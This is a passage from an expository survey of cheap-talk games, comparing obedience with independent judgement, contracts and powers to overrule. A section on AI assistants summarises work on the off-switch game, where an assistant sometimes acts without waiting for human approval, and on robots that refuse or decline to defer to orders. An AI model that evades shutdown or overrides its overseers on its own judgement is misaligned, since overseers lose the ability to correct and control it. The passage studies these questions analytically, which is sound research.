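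In *Information Design in Cheap Talk* (2022), the principal chooses in advance how much to learn. She can match any ordinary cheap-talk equilibrium by learning only what she would have reported in it and reporting that truthfully. So if the agent can see how much she has chosen to learn, having this choice can't lower her best available payoff.

### The difficulty of finding a good equilibrium

A babbling equilibrium is easy to find, but a better one may be hard to find even when it exists. Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* that finding the principal's best equilibrium is *NP-hard*, and so is finding one that comes within a certain small constant of her best payoff. The same holds for the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. Roughly, this means that a fast method for every such game would also give fast methods for a huge class of other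 problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

The proof turns a logic puzzle into a cheap-talk game. The puzzle is to assign true or false to each variable in a list without violating any of a set of conditions, each involving three variables. In the game, the principal's choice of which states share a message corresponds to a choice of values. Her payoff rises with each variable that receives a value, but she would lose more by violating a condition than she could gain. Finding her best equilibrium would therefore solve the puzzle.

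It is also hard to tell whether talk can help at all. Deciding whether some equilibrium gives the principal more than babbling is NP-complete, and so is the same question for the agent. This puts both among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. So although talk won't hurt the agent on average, the agent may have no practical way to find out whether it could help.

These results concern games in which both the number of states and the number of actions can grow. With a fixed number of states, an exhaustive search finds the principal's best equilibrium reasonably fast. With two actions, it is enough to check one strategy, in which the principal names the action she prefers in each state and breaks ties in the agent's favour. If the agent would obey, this is her best equilibrium. Otherwise, she can't do better than babbling. Babichenko and colleagues leave open whether a fast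 method exists for three actions.

The principal's best rule is much easier to compute if she can commit to it. It then has to satisfy only the obedience condition, which is a list of linear inequalities, so a linear program finds it quickly. Without commitment, she must also be willing to send each message in every state where the rule calls for it, and she can't give a new message a meaning just by starting to use it. Babichenko and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the combination of these two restrictions, since linear programming could still handle either one alone.

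## Obeying as a policy or judging each instruction

So far the agent has judged each message before acting on it. Suppose instead that the team leader can commit to building whatever the manager requests, and that her bias is 0.05. She asks for θ + 0.05 in every market and gets the plant she wants, so her loss is zero. Each plant is 0.05 too large for him, so his loss is b² = 0.0025. When he judged her messages, he lost 0.0159 even in the best equilibrium. He therefore does better by committing to obey than by choosing the size that looks best to him after each message.

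### Why obedience can beat judgement

Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, made this comparison for investors and their financial advisers. An investor who does exactly what the adviser says is in the position of the obedient team leader. An agent that judges messages in an equilibrium with N intervals loses 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3. Subtracting b² gives the advantage of obedience:

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 4)/3.

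This is positive whenever N is at least 2, so obeying beats judging at every bias below ¼, where talk can be informative. From ¼ upwards, babbling is the only equilibrium, and an agent that judges loses 1/12. Obeying is still better until b² reaches 1/12, at a bias of 1/(2√3), or about 0.289. Between ¼ and 0.289, the team leader would ignore the manager's instructions if he were free to choose, but he would still gain by promising to obey them.

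| Bias b | Agent's loss, judging | Agent's loss, obeying everything | Agent's loss, obeying up to a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.12 | 0.0352 | 0.0144 | 0.0121 |
| 0.20 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
| 0.27 | 0.0833 | 0.0729 | 0.0467 |
| 0.30 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |

An agent who judges each instruction makes the best use of each message, but the messages are vague. In the strongest market, where the team leader wants a plant of 1, he builds 0.733 if he judges and 1.05 if he obeys. The difference matters most when interests are close. For a small bias b, he loses about b/3 by judging and b² by obeying, so at b = 0.01 his loss from judging is about 33 times as large.

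The last column shows his loss if he obeys every instruction up to 1 − b and builds 1 − b when she asks for more. Bengt Holmström had shown in the 1970s that this cap gives the best set of plants to let her choose from. With a bias of 0.05, the cap is 9.5 million euros. She wants at least that much when the market supports between 9 and 10 million. The average of those markets is also 9.5 million, so he would choose the cap if he knew only that she wanted at least that much. His loss falls to b² − (4/3)b³, which is lower than under silence at any bias below ½. But he has to know her bias to set the cap, which he doesn't need to know to obey every instruction.

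Obeying can beat judging even when the manager is not well informed. Ottaviani considers an adviser who knows the state with probability t and otherwise has a worthless signal that looks just like a good one. Obeying still beats judging whenever talk can convey information. However, obeying is better than hearing nothing from the manager only when the bias is below about 0.289t. If the manager's data are worthless half the time, that limit falls to about 0.144.

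### The same result with the ranks reversed

Economists know this result mainly in the reverse case, where a boss defers to a subordinate. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) finds that an uninformed boss should let a better-informed subordinate decide, rather than ask for advice and then decide, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large compared with the boss's uncertainty.

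Dessein's boss lacks the information and would otherwise choose the action, so the boss corresponds to the agent here, and the subordinate to the principal. If the boss delegates, the subordinate's favourite action is taken in every state, just as the manager's is when the team leader obeys. The payoffs are therefore the same, and so is the comparison with cheap talk. However, a boss who delegates doesn't have to carry out the decision, while the team leader has to build each oversized plant himself.

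Dessein also finds that a boss who delegates but keeps a veto usually does worse than one who gives it up, unless the conflict is extreme. A team leader who promises to obey but reserves the right to refuse keeps a similar veto. He is still judging her instructions, at least in part, and she has to choose her words with that in mind.

Whether the team leader does better by obeying or by judging each message depends on how he and the manager disagree. If the manager wants plants to vary only a quarter as much as the market does, he loses 0.0469 by obeying her and 0.0208 by judging her two messages. She wants to make too little use of what she knows, so he does better when he hears the news from her and chooses the plant himself.

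Whether obeying or judging is better also depends on what the principal can see. *Informational control and organizational design* finds that Dessein's ranking for similar preferences reverses if the uninformed side can restrict how precise the expert's information is. For example, when the manager saw only which tenth of the range demand fell in, the team leader who judged her messages lost about a third as much as he would by obeying her when she sees everything. She would still rather see everything and be obeyed, since she then loses nothing.

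A promise to obey may change what the principal chooses to learn. In *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, an expert chooses how much to learn about his own ideal action and how much about the decision-maker's. If the expert has the power to decide, as a principal does when the agent has promised to obey, he learns what is best for himself and does it. If he can only advise, the decision-maker discounts advice based on such self-serving research, which in some cases leads the expert to gather information that is equally useful to both.

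### A promise the agent wants to break

However, the team leader's obedience makes her instructions so informative that he has a reason to disobey them. When she asks for a plant of 0.55, he can work out that the market supports 0.5, and he would rather build 0.5. Breaking his word would reduce his loss by b² every time, but if she expected him to break it, they would return to the partition equilibrium.

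Ottaviani models the case where only some agents obey. Suppose the manager instructs many team leaders. A share q of them take her literally, but she can't tell which ones. In one equilibrium she asks for θ + b/q. Those who obey build that, and the others subtract b/q and build θ. The average plant is then θ + b, which is what she wants.

With a bias of 0.05 and half the team leaders obeying, she overstates by 0.1. The obedient ones lose 0.01 each and the others lose nothing, for an average of 0.005. If only one in ten obeys, she overstates by 0.5, and the obedient lose 0.25 each, a hundred times what they would lose if everyone obeyed. The average loss is 0.025, larger than in the best equilibrium where everyone judges each instruction. Teaching some investors to correct for their advisers' bias can therefore make investors as a group worse off, though Ottaviani suspects this may not hold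 if the possible investments have an upper limit.

Every team leader would prefer to judge instructions while the others obey. If judging takes no effort and nobody can commit to obeying, they all judge, and each loses 0.0159. But if the effort of working out what lies behind an instruction lowers an agent's payoff by more than b², universal obedience can be self-sustaining, because the agent would lose more through that effort than it gained from what it worked out.

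The agent can also have reason to obey without having promised to. Suppose the manager is equally likely to want 0.05 too much or 0.05 too little, and only she knows which. When she asks for 0.6, the market supports either 0.55 or 0.65 with equal odds, so 0.6 is the team leader's own best choice. In Ottaviani's equilibrium for this case, the principal asks for what she wants if it lies between b and 1 − b, and for the nearer limit otherwise. The agent obeys, and its loss is b² − (4/3)b³, the same as under the capped promise.

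### When the promise buys nothing

In the contractor problem, the team leader gains nothing by promising to obey unless the manager pays him. If his interests match hers often enough, he follows her instructions anyway. Otherwise the promise makes him worse off, by 0.5 on average in the earlier example where their interests matched 70 per cent of the time. The manager gains 1 from that promise, so she could pay him more than he loses and still benefit.

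The agent's promise to obey changes what the principal tells him in only one of the two games. In the contractor game, she names the contractor she wants whether or not he has promised, so he learns nothing extra by committing himself. In the game about plants, his promise leads her to give an exact figure instead of one of three vague messages. Committing to obey helps the agent when it makes the principal more precise and their remaining disagreement is small.

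### Assistants that learn from imperfect orders

A principal may also give bad instructions by mistake. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study this problem in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), where a person and a robot want exactly the same thing. Only the person knows how much each feature of an action matters, and she orders the robot to take one action after another. She usually orders good actions but sometimes makes mistakes, and the worse an action is, the less likely she is to order it. The robot can obey every order, or it can estimate her preferences from all her orders so far and take the action that is best according to that estimate.

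If a person never makes mistakes, the best robot always obeys her. Her latest order is the best action under every set of preferences that fits her orders so far, so it is also best on average. If she does make mistakes, a robot with a correct model of her does better than one that always obeys. In the long run, it follows her order only when that order is the best action. Less reliable people can eventually gain more from such a robot, but it learns more slowly from them because their orders are noisier evidence of what they want.

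In the simulations, the person chose among 10 actions, each with 10 features. The features and her preferences were random. As the theory predicts, the robot that inferred her preferences got more reward than the obedient one and obeyed less as it learned more.

Milli and colleagues then gave the robot a wrong model. When the model included irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it should have but still did better than one that always obeyed, and it eventually gained as much as a robot with the right model. When the model lacked features, the robot obeyed too little and could do worse than one that always obeyed. For example, suppose an assistant that books flights models price and duration but not legroom. If a tall traveller who usually picks cheap, short flights orders a more expensive, slower one with more legroom, the assistant treats the order as a mistake and books something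 else.

The proposed remedy is a trial period in which the robot obeys the first ten orders, whatever it thinks of them. For each order, it also works out what it would have done if that order were its only evidence about the person's preferences. A robot that infers the preferences under which the order is most likely should nearly always agree with a single order, because some set of preferences usually makes the ordered action the best one. If it often disagrees, its model is probably missing something, and it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this check raised the robot's earnings when its model was missing features and did not reduce them in the long run when no features were missing.

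This 2017 work uses small artificial problems, and the person in it makes only one simple kind of mistake. Its case for obedience also differs from Ottaviani's, in which the agent should commit to obeying because the principal reveals less when the agent uses its own judgement. Here the principal would say the same things anyway, and obedience protects her from a robot that is wrong about her.

### When the assistant knows something too

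In the *off-switch game*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, an AI system can act at once, shut itself down, or wait for a person to approve the action or switch the system off. The system and the person want the same outcome, but only the person knows what it is. If she is rational, the system loses nothing by waiting for her. An assistant may also have information that the person lacks, and *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), models this by giving each side private information. Since both sides can also act, neither is simply the principal.

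In the main example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Only she knows which version of the operating system she has, and only the assistant knows whether its code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows what both gain if the code runs; otherwise they get 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

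If the assistant always waits, the principal does best to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which earns them (5 − 1)/4 = 1 on average. If the assistant instead runs legacy code at once and waits only when the code is modern, they earn 7/4. She still approves on version 2.0, and they also gain the 3 from legacy code on version 1.0. Waiting now works as a message, because the assistant does it only when the code is modern.

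An assistant may act alone because it can't tell the person what it knows. With enough messages to report everything it sees, it can always defer without loss. But Garber and colleagues show that having only a few messages can make it defer less than having none. In the next table, the assistant sees the column and the person sees the row. The four rows are equally likely, and the three columns have probabilities of 5, 5 and 90 per cent. Each cell gives the shared payoff from acting multiplied by the probability of its column, so the average payoff is the sum of the cells in which the action goes ahead, divided by four.

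| Person sees | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| Row 2 | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| Row 3 | −10 | −10 | 1.5 |
| Row 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

- **No messages.** If the assistant always waits, the person approves only in row 4, and they average 30/4 = 7.5. If it acts at once in column 3 and waits otherwise, they average 29.5/4, so always waiting is best.
- **Two messages.** The assistant can use one message for column 1 and the other for column 2. She then approves in rows 1 and 4 after the first message and in rows 2 and 4 after the second. In column 3 the assistant acts without asking. They average 39.5/4, or about 9.9.
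- **Three messages.** The assistant reports the column, always waits, and they average 41.5/4, or about 10.4.

With two messages, the assistant could still always wait if it sent the same message in columns 1 and 3. She would then approve in row 1, which is slightly bad in column 3, and refuse in row 3, which is slightly good there. They would average 39/4, a little less than if it acted alone in column 3. So adding a second message cuts the share of cases in which it waits from 100 per cent to 10 per cent. (The paper has 1 where the table has 1.5. With 1, the two policies tie at 39/4, so always waiting would remain optimal; the small increase breaks the tie.)

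More messages never lower the best joint payoff, since the two can always ignore them. But they can make the assistant defer less often, as can giving the person more information. Garber and colleagues assume that asking her carries no penalty, that she is rational and that the two interact only once, and they leave open how often such examples arise in practice. They also point out that the payoffs may not capture everything she cares about. If the payoffs leave something out, an assistant that maximises them by avoiding her off switch is a cause for concern.

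The same game changes if the person makes mistakes when the system asks her. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, model a person who sends a robot a list of comparisons between options, such as risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The robot estimates her tastes from these comparisons, then can make a new recipe, stay with the old one or let her decide. She sometimes confuses options that are close in value.

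If the robot is certain which option its principal prefers, it should never defer to her, since she could only introduce an error. An uncertain robot may do better to defer. If the possible gain from switching to a new recipe equals the possible loss, the robot should defer when she is less likely than it is to choose wrongly. In 1,000 simulated cases with 30 noisy comparisons each, a robot that kept only a single best estimate of her tastes never deferred, while robots that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

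Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers should avoid models that give no measure of uncertainty. But uncertainty doesn't guarantee deference, because an uncertain robot will still decide for itself if it thinks the human is careless enough. If asking the human has a downside, a robot that is certain of her preferences won't defer to her even if she never makes mistakes.

### Refusing only what is dangerous

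A guide dog obeys most commands but won't step into traffic. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models this with a leader who gives orders and a follower who obeys or refuses. The leader can tell which actions reach the goal, but only the follower can tell harmful actions from neutral ones. The leader gets 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for coming to harm. The follower gets 1 for refusing a harmful order and −1 for refusing a harmless one.

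In a single round, the follower does best to refuse harmful orders and obey all others, and the leader orders an action that reaches the goal if such an action exists. The follower needs no reward for reaching the goal, so its designer can leave the goal to the leader. The follower's right to refuse helps the leader, whereas in Dessein's model keeping a veto usually hurts the boss. The follower refuses because of something the leader can't see, but the boss has no private information to guide the veto.

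Over many rounds, the leader and follower can fall into what Hornig and Mirsky call a *safety trap*, a set of situations from which no safe action leads towards the goal. The leader keeps giving orders, some of them harmful, and the follower earns 1 each time it refuses a harmful one, so it would rather be in the trap than finish the task. Hornig and Mirsky argue that a leader who insists on actions that reach the goal can prevent this wherever such actions exist, because the follower loses 1 with every refusal. The follower prefers the trap only because they reward it for preventing harm. If it only lost points for allowing harm, it would have no reason to prefer being there. They also assume that the surroundings don't change and that the follower recognises every hazard.

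Because a follower can be wrong, it matters who makes the final decision. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, propose that a machine should give reasons for each refusal, and that those reasons should determine whether the user can overrule it. A user who accepts liability could overrule a refusal made on legal or ethical grounds, but not a refusal that protects bystanders, who haven't agreed to the risk. The proposal is less settled about dangers to the user. They would let a surgeon overrule a medical robot that considers an operation too risky, and they argue that people should generally be able to accept risks to themselves, but they would not let a blind person order a robot guide dog into the path of a car.

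## Contracts and the power to overrule

So far, the manager could influence the team leader only by talking to him, unless he chose to bind himself. Real managers usually also have some formal power. A contract may entitle her to order certain plants outright, or she may be able to change a plant after the team leader has chosen its size. Such powers also affect how much he believes the other things she says, and sometimes they make him believe her less.

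### A short list of enforceable orders

In 1951 Herbert Simon described employment as a deal in which a worker accepts a fixed wage and in return carries out any order within an agreed range. *Strategic Information Transmission in the Employment Relationship* (Blume and Deimen, 2025) adds cheap talk to this deal. Before the principal learns the state, she offers a contract with a fixed wage and a list of actions, which is limited because detailed contracts take effort to write. Once she knows the state, she can order any action on the list, and the agent must carry it out. If she gives no order, she can only talk, and the agent does what it thinks best.

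Suppose the manager's bias is 0.05, the contract can specify only one plant size, and the team leader gives equal weight to his wage and the size of the plant. Without a contract, the manager's messages lead to at most three different plant sizes. With the best contract, they lead to four, and she can order a fifth. For these numbers, the model gives the following arrangement.

| The market supports | What she does | Plant |
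|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.05 | talks | 0.025 |
| 0.05 to 0.30 | talks | 0.175 |
| 0.30 to 0.50 | orders | 0.525 |
| 0.50 to 0.65 | talks | 0.575 |
| 0.65 to 1 | talks | 0.825 |

With talk alone, each interval has to be 0.2 longer than the one below it, so that the next plant up is too big to tempt the manager to exaggerate. Here the lengths are 0.05 and 0.25 below the ordered plant's interval, then 0.15 and 0.35 above it, so they start growing again from a smaller value. This is possible because the ordered plant's size doesn't depend on what the team leader infers. If the manager merely told him that the market supported between 0.30 and 0.50, he would build 0.4, and she would be tempted to say the same in somewhat weaker markets. The contract fixes the plant at 0.525, which is too big for her in those markets, so the interval doesn't have to be long to discourage exaggeration.

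The ordered plant also separates messages about weak markets from messages about strong ones. When the manager's ideal is below 0.525, she would rather order 0.525 than persuade the team leader to choose anything larger. When her ideal is above 0.525, she would rather order it than get anything smaller. Her ideal is 0.525 when the market supports 0.475, so that point divides the range of markets into two parts, which Blume and Deimen call *topics*. In each topic, she and the team leader play a separate cheap-talk game. A longer list of orders creates more topics, with one between each pair of neighbouring orders and one at each end.

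Both sides gain from the single order even before counting the wage. Each has an expected loss of about 0.0090, compared with 0.0184 for her and 0.0159 for him in the best equilibrium without a contract.

A second order doesn't increase the amount of talk any further at this bias. The best pair of plants is about 0.33 and 0.70, and her messages then lead to three plants, one in each topic. At a bias of 0.02, talk can lead to up to six plants with two orders, compared with five without a contract. At a bias of 0.0005, it can lead to up to 53 with two orders and 32 without a contract.

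When the bias is small, the best contract makes the topics roughly equal in length. A longer topic allows more messages, but the highest ones have to be vague. Blume and Deimen prove that for any two topics that lie between orders and entirely within the range of states, the maximum number of actions that talk can induce differs by at most one.

### What the wage does

The wage has to be high enough for the team leader to accept the contract, so the manager pays in advance for plants he will dislike. Let ξ be the weight he puts on the plant and 1 − ξ the weight he puts on money. After allowing for the wage she must offer, she does best to choose the contract that maximises the average of

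(1 − ξ)u_P + ξu_A.

After they sign, the wage is the same whatever she orders, so she considers only her own payoff. With ξ = 0.5 and a bias of 0.05, she prefers plants of θ + 0.025 when she writes the contract but θ + 0.05 when she uses it. A shorter list can therefore protect her from her own later choices.

With extreme conflict, she lists only one plant and never talks. In the plant example, Blume and Deimen call conflict extreme when ξb is at least 1. Suppose ξ is 0.5 and she wants 2.5 more than the market supports. She will later want a plant of at least 2.5, even in the weakest market, but at signing the largest plant she could want, for the strongest market, is 2.25. If she left herself a choice between two plants, she would sometimes pick the larger, although at signing she prefers the smaller for every market. She therefore lists a single plant of 1.75 and orders it whatever she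 learns. Informative messages would create the same problem, since she would use them to get larger plants.

If the bias is small enough, the best contract leaves at most two of the available orders unused, and the principal's messages still lead to at least two different actions. If the bias is larger but the agent cares mostly about money, the principal uses every available order. Blume and Deimen also show that, under their regularity conditions, the best contract either lists at most two actions or falls at most two short of the number allowed.

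These results depend on the fixed wage. If the list were unlimited and the wage could rise by 2ξb for each extra unit of plant size, the manager would take the team leader's preferences into account in every order. She would choose θ + (1 − ξ)b, the right plant in each market, without any talk. With an unlimited list and a fixed wage, she also has no need to talk, but she does better to limit her authority. For moderate conflict, the largest plant on the list is then 1 + b(1 − 2ξ). As ξ approaches 1, this size approaches 1 − b, the cap that suited the team leader best when he promised to obey.

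### Orders for particular states

The contract above lists plants but doesn't specify when the manager may order each one. In *Contracts versus Communication* (Blume, Deimen and Inoue, 2021), each clause specifies a range of states and the action to take in them, and a court can check afterwards whether the clause applied. The principal therefore can't misuse an order, and she always uses every clause available.

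Their simplest example has three states. The agent wants to match the state, while the principal wants the action for the next state up. The principal can't be truthful about all three, because in the lowest state she would claim the middle one. If a contract fixes the action for the middle state, her only possible lie in the lowest state is to claim the highest, which would lead to a higher action than she wants. She can then tell the truth about the two states left open.

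In the plant example, a manager with a bias of 0.05 needs ten clauses before the best contract covers every market and she stops talking. With fewer, she leaves some markets out of the contract and talks about those, using clauses to separate some of them from others. As the bias shrinks, talk replaces clauses in almost every market, because a few fixed plants can't match the precision of talk between people who nearly agree.

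### Overruling the agent afterwards

A contract lets the manager impose a plant before the team leader acts. Levit (2017), in *When Words Speak Louder Without Actions*, studies a principal who can step in afterwards:

1. The principal learns the state and sends a message.
2. The agent chooses an action.
3. The principal sees the action and may change it, at a cost to herself and possibly to the agent.

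Levit's agent wants larger projects than the principal does, but the results also hold when the principal wants larger ones, so the manager can still want 0.05 more than the team leader. Suppose that changing a plant's size by Δ lowers the manager's payoff by δΔ² and the team leader's by τΔ². The manager might lose time making the correction, and the team leader might be embarrassed or have his reputation damaged.

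She never corrects a plant completely, because the last small improvement is worth less to her than the effort it takes. With quadratic losses, she closes a share 1/(1 + δ) of the gap between his plant and her ideal.

The team leader can exploit this. Suppose δ = 1 and τ = 0, so that she closes half the gap and corrections don't hurt him. If he knows the market supports 0.5, he wants a plant of 0.5 and she wants 0.55. If he builds 0.5, she will enlarge it to 0.525, so he builds 0.45 instead and she enlarges it to 0.5. In Levit's original version, the agent likewise chooses a project even larger than he wants because he expects her to cut it back.

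The manager now has more reason to exaggerate demand, since she expects him to start too low. He knows this and trusts her less. Levit shows that, if every state is equally likely, talk works exactly as it would without intervention between two players with a bias of

β = b(1 + δ)/(δ + τ/δ).

This is larger than b when δ exceeds τ, that is, when a correction hurts the principal more than the agent. The table applies the formula to a true bias of 0.05, assuming the principal and agent play the equilibrium with the most intervals.

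| Her power to overrule | Effective bias β | Intervals | Manager's loss | Team leader's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 3 | 0.0184 | 0.0159 |
| δ = 1, τ = 0 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.0204 | 0.0077 |
| δ = 0.25, τ = 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.0292 | 0.0033 |
| δ = 0.25, τ = 0.25 | 0.05 | 3 | 0.0037 | 0.0052 |
| δ = 0.25, τ = 1 | 0.015 | 6 | 0.0010 | 0.0056 |

### Calling her bluff

The agent has a second reason to disobey. The principal corrects him only when she knows his action is bad enough to justify the effort, so her response depends on information that her message left out.

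Suppose the bias is 0.12 and the team leader can build only a small plant for 1.3 million euros or a large one for 6.3 million, the two sizes from the best equilibrium at that bias. The manager says "build large" whenever the market supports a plant costing more than 2.6 million. When there is no power to overrule, the team leader obeys, because those markets support a 6.3 million plant on average.

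Suppose she can now replace a small plant with a large one, with δ = 0.5 and τ = 0. She does so only if the market supports more than 3.85 million. When he hears "build large", he can build small anyway and wait to see whether she replaces the plant. If she does, the market supports more than 3.85 million, and he too prefers the large plant. If she doesn't, the market supports between 2.6 and 3.85 million, where the small plant is better for him on average. He therefore now builds small whatever she says.

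In this example, the agent disobeys whenever δ is below 0.96. When δ is above 0.96, the principal overrules him so rarely that he can no longer count on her to correct a bad mistake.

### When she is better off without the power

In the table's third row, the manager's power prevents informative talk and raises her loss from 0.0184 to 0.0292. If the two of them couldn't talk at all, the power would reduce her loss from 0.0858 to 0.0292, so it hurts her only because it makes him stop listening. Levit proves that such cases exist whenever informative talk is possible without the power. In one of his examples, which corresponds to a bias of 0.125 on the scale used here with τ = 0.05, they occur when δ is between 0.35 and 0.9. The comparison assumes that the players would use an informative equilibrium if there were one. If they would babble anyway, she is better off with the power in these cases.

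The published version, *Words Speak Louder without Actions* (Levit 2020), stresses that the harm to the principal is especially likely when intervention costs little or the conflict of interest is severe. It also finds that the agent gains when the principal loses, as in the second and third rows.

The threat of a correction supports obedience when the correction hurts the agent more than the principal. In the last row, to avoid a correction, the team leader stays close to what the principal wants, so she has less reason to exaggerate and can use six messages. Even a small penalty for him is enough if overruling him hurts her little enough, because β falls towards zero as δ does. But if he suffers no penalty at all, making corrections hurt her less only makes him start further from her ideal.

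The manager could solve the problem more directly if she could commit to changing every plant to exactly her ideal size, whatever the effort. The team leader would then have no influence over the final size, and if corrections hurt him even slightly, he would build his best estimate of what she wanted. She could tell him the truth and would never have to correct anything. This works only if he believes she would make even corrections that weren't worth the effort.

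### What weakens the threat

The penalty stops working if the agent has relevant information of his own. Levit considers a state that is the sum of two independent parts, with each side knowing one. When the team leader builds an unusually small plant, the manager infers that he has seen weak demand, so she doesn't correct it more forcefully. In the equilibria Levit studies, where the agent's choice is a linear function of what he knows, the effective bias is b(1 + δ)/δ, however much corrections hurt him. With the numbers in the table's last row, and if her part of the state still ranges from 0 to 1, the effective bias would rise from about 0.015 to 0.25, and she would go from six messages to babbling.

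Profit-sharing has a similar side effect. It brings the agent's preferred action closer to the principal's, but it also gives the principal less to gain from a correction and makes the agent care more about profit relative to the embarrassment. In the quadratic case, the power to overrule harms talk once the agent's share exceeds τ/(τ + δ). In an example with τ = 0.05 and δ = 0.4, the principal would choose a share of 48 per cent without the power and 38 per cent with it. Talk would be informative only without the power, and she would be better off without it.

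The harm also arises when every correction takes the same effort, whatever its size. Suppose that effort is small enough that the manager would correct any plant more than 0.05 from her ideal, and that corrections don't hurt the team leader. Then no informative partition equilibrium exists. The team leader builds a plant of size 0.05, the smallest the manager could ever want, and leaves her to enlarge it.

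Levit applies the model to company boards and predicts that large, busy or divided boards will give more effective advice, because they find it harder to overrule a chief executive. He suggests looking for evidence in board minutes but does not test the prediction.

### Threats that only help

According to Levit, a principal's power to intervene can harm communication only if she can change the agent's action and the agent values the information she bases the change on. Older models in which enforcement helps communication lack at least one of these features.

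*Veto Threats* (Matthews 1989) models bargaining over legislation between a president, the principal, and Congress, the agent. The president, who alone knows her preferences, speaks first. Congress then proposes a bill, which she signs or vetoes. Congress cares about her preferences only because they determine whether she will veto. Without a veto it would have no reason to listen, so the threat can only improve communication. The improvement is limited because, in the informative equilibrium, she says only which of two sets her preferences belong to, and Congress proposes either its favourite bill or a compromise. Oddly, she sometimes vetoes the compromise but never the favourite.

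In *Cheap Talk with an Exit Option* (Shimizu 2016), the state matters to both sides, as in Levit's model, but the principal can't correct the action. She can only leave, which gives each side a fixed payoff. Suppose the manager, with her bias of 0.05, would leave if a plant missed her ideal by more than 0.05, and her leaving would make the team leader at least 0.01 worse off than in his best outcome. She can then divide the markets into ten equal intervals instead of three unequal ones. For each interval he builds the midpoint plus 0.05, because she would leave in the interval's strongest market if the plant were any smaller. She never actually leaves, and both do better than with talk alone, with losses of about 0.0033 for him and 0.0008 for her.

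As the principal becomes more willing to leave, the intervals shrink and the result approaches full obedience. This works even when the bias is too large for ordinary talk to work, as long as her departure would hurt the agent enough. If its payoff after her departure improves, the agent may stop trying to keep her and end up worse off. In one of Shimizu's examples, when this payoff rises just past 0.75, the principal's messages stop carrying information and the agent's average equilibrium payoff falls from about 0.92 to 0.83.

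Dismissal works as a punishment too. In *Disobedience and Authority* (Marino, Matsusaka and Zabojnik, 2006), a principal can't do the work or overrule the agent, but she can replace him after the first of two periods. Her order is effective only if she would dismiss him for disobeying and he would rather obey than lose the job. Suppose the right action is worth 10 to her in each period, and a replacement has a 60 per cent chance of choosing it unprompted. She dismisses a disobedient agent only if replacing him costs her less than 6. If the agent gets 5 in each period from doing what he likes and values next period's payoffs at 80 per cent of today's, he obeys only if dismissal would cost him more than 1.25 on top of the 5 he would lose next period.

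Marino and colleagues found support for this in surveys of US organisations, where workers had more autonomy if they were harder to replace or had good prospects elsewhere. The model also implies that bonuses can weaken the threat of dismissal. If the principal can offer a bonus, she can keep the disobedient agent and pay him 5 to do the right thing in the second period, which leaves her with 5. A replacement is worth 6 to her on average, so she now dismisses him only if replacing him costs her no more than 1. An agent who knows that she would rather pay him than replace him has less reason to obey her first order.

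## When the agent is unsure what the principal wants, and when instructions repeat

In the contractor problem, the team leader knows how often the manager's interests match his, but not whether they match this time. He might try to find out, for example by checking who owns the two firms. Suppose again that the right firm gains him 1 and the wrong one loses him 4, so he follows her only if p, the probability that their interests match, is at least 0.8. She gets 1 if he hires the firm she wants.

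If he learns that they agree, he hires the firm she names and both get 1. If he learns that they disagree, nothing she says can persuade him, so he hires nobody and both get 0. Since they agree with probability p, each gets p on average.

| p | He gets, agreement hidden | She gets, agreement hidden | Each gets, agreement public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 |

The agent gains from publicity at every p between 0 and 1, but the principal gains only when p is below 0.8. At p = 0.6, the agent would ignore the principal without publicity, even when she was right, so both gain from it. At p = 0.9, publicity lets him avoid a loss of 4 in one case out of ten, but she no longer gets her way in that case.

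She can't provide this publicity just by talking, since she would claim to agree in any case.

### When it is better not to know the bias

Theoretical work cited in *Clearly Biased Experts* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2008) shows that disclosing a bias can make communication worse. Morgan and Stocken, and separately Dimitrakas and Sarafidis, showed this for a bias of uncertain size, and Li and Madarász showed it for a bias of uncertain direction. Many laws, however, are based on the assumption that disclosure helps. The paper mentions US rules that make investment advisers reveal conflicts of interest and lobbyists reveal their clients.

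In the plant problem, uncertainty about the manager's bias can help or hurt. In the table below, the manager always knows her own bias. In each of the first two rows, her possible biases are equally likely. In the last row, there is a three in four chance that she wants exactly what the team leader wants, and otherwise she wants 7 million euros more. The losses are averages over the possible biases.

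| Possible biases | His loss, bias hidden | His loss, bias public | Her loss, bias hidden | Her loss, bias public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 or −0.05 | 0.0023 | 0.0159 | 0.0003 | 0.0184 |
| 0.10 or 0.24 | 0.0502 | 0.0546 | 0.0793 | 0.0884 |
| 0 or 0.70 | 0.0370 | 0.0208 | 0.1012 | 0.1433 |

In the first row, Ottaviani's case, the manager may want too much or too little, and the team leader does best to build what she asks for. Once he knows the direction of her bias, he corrects for it, and communication is again limited to three vague messages. In *To Disclose or Not to Disclose*, Li (2003) finds that disclosure never benefits either side when the direction of the bias is unknown.

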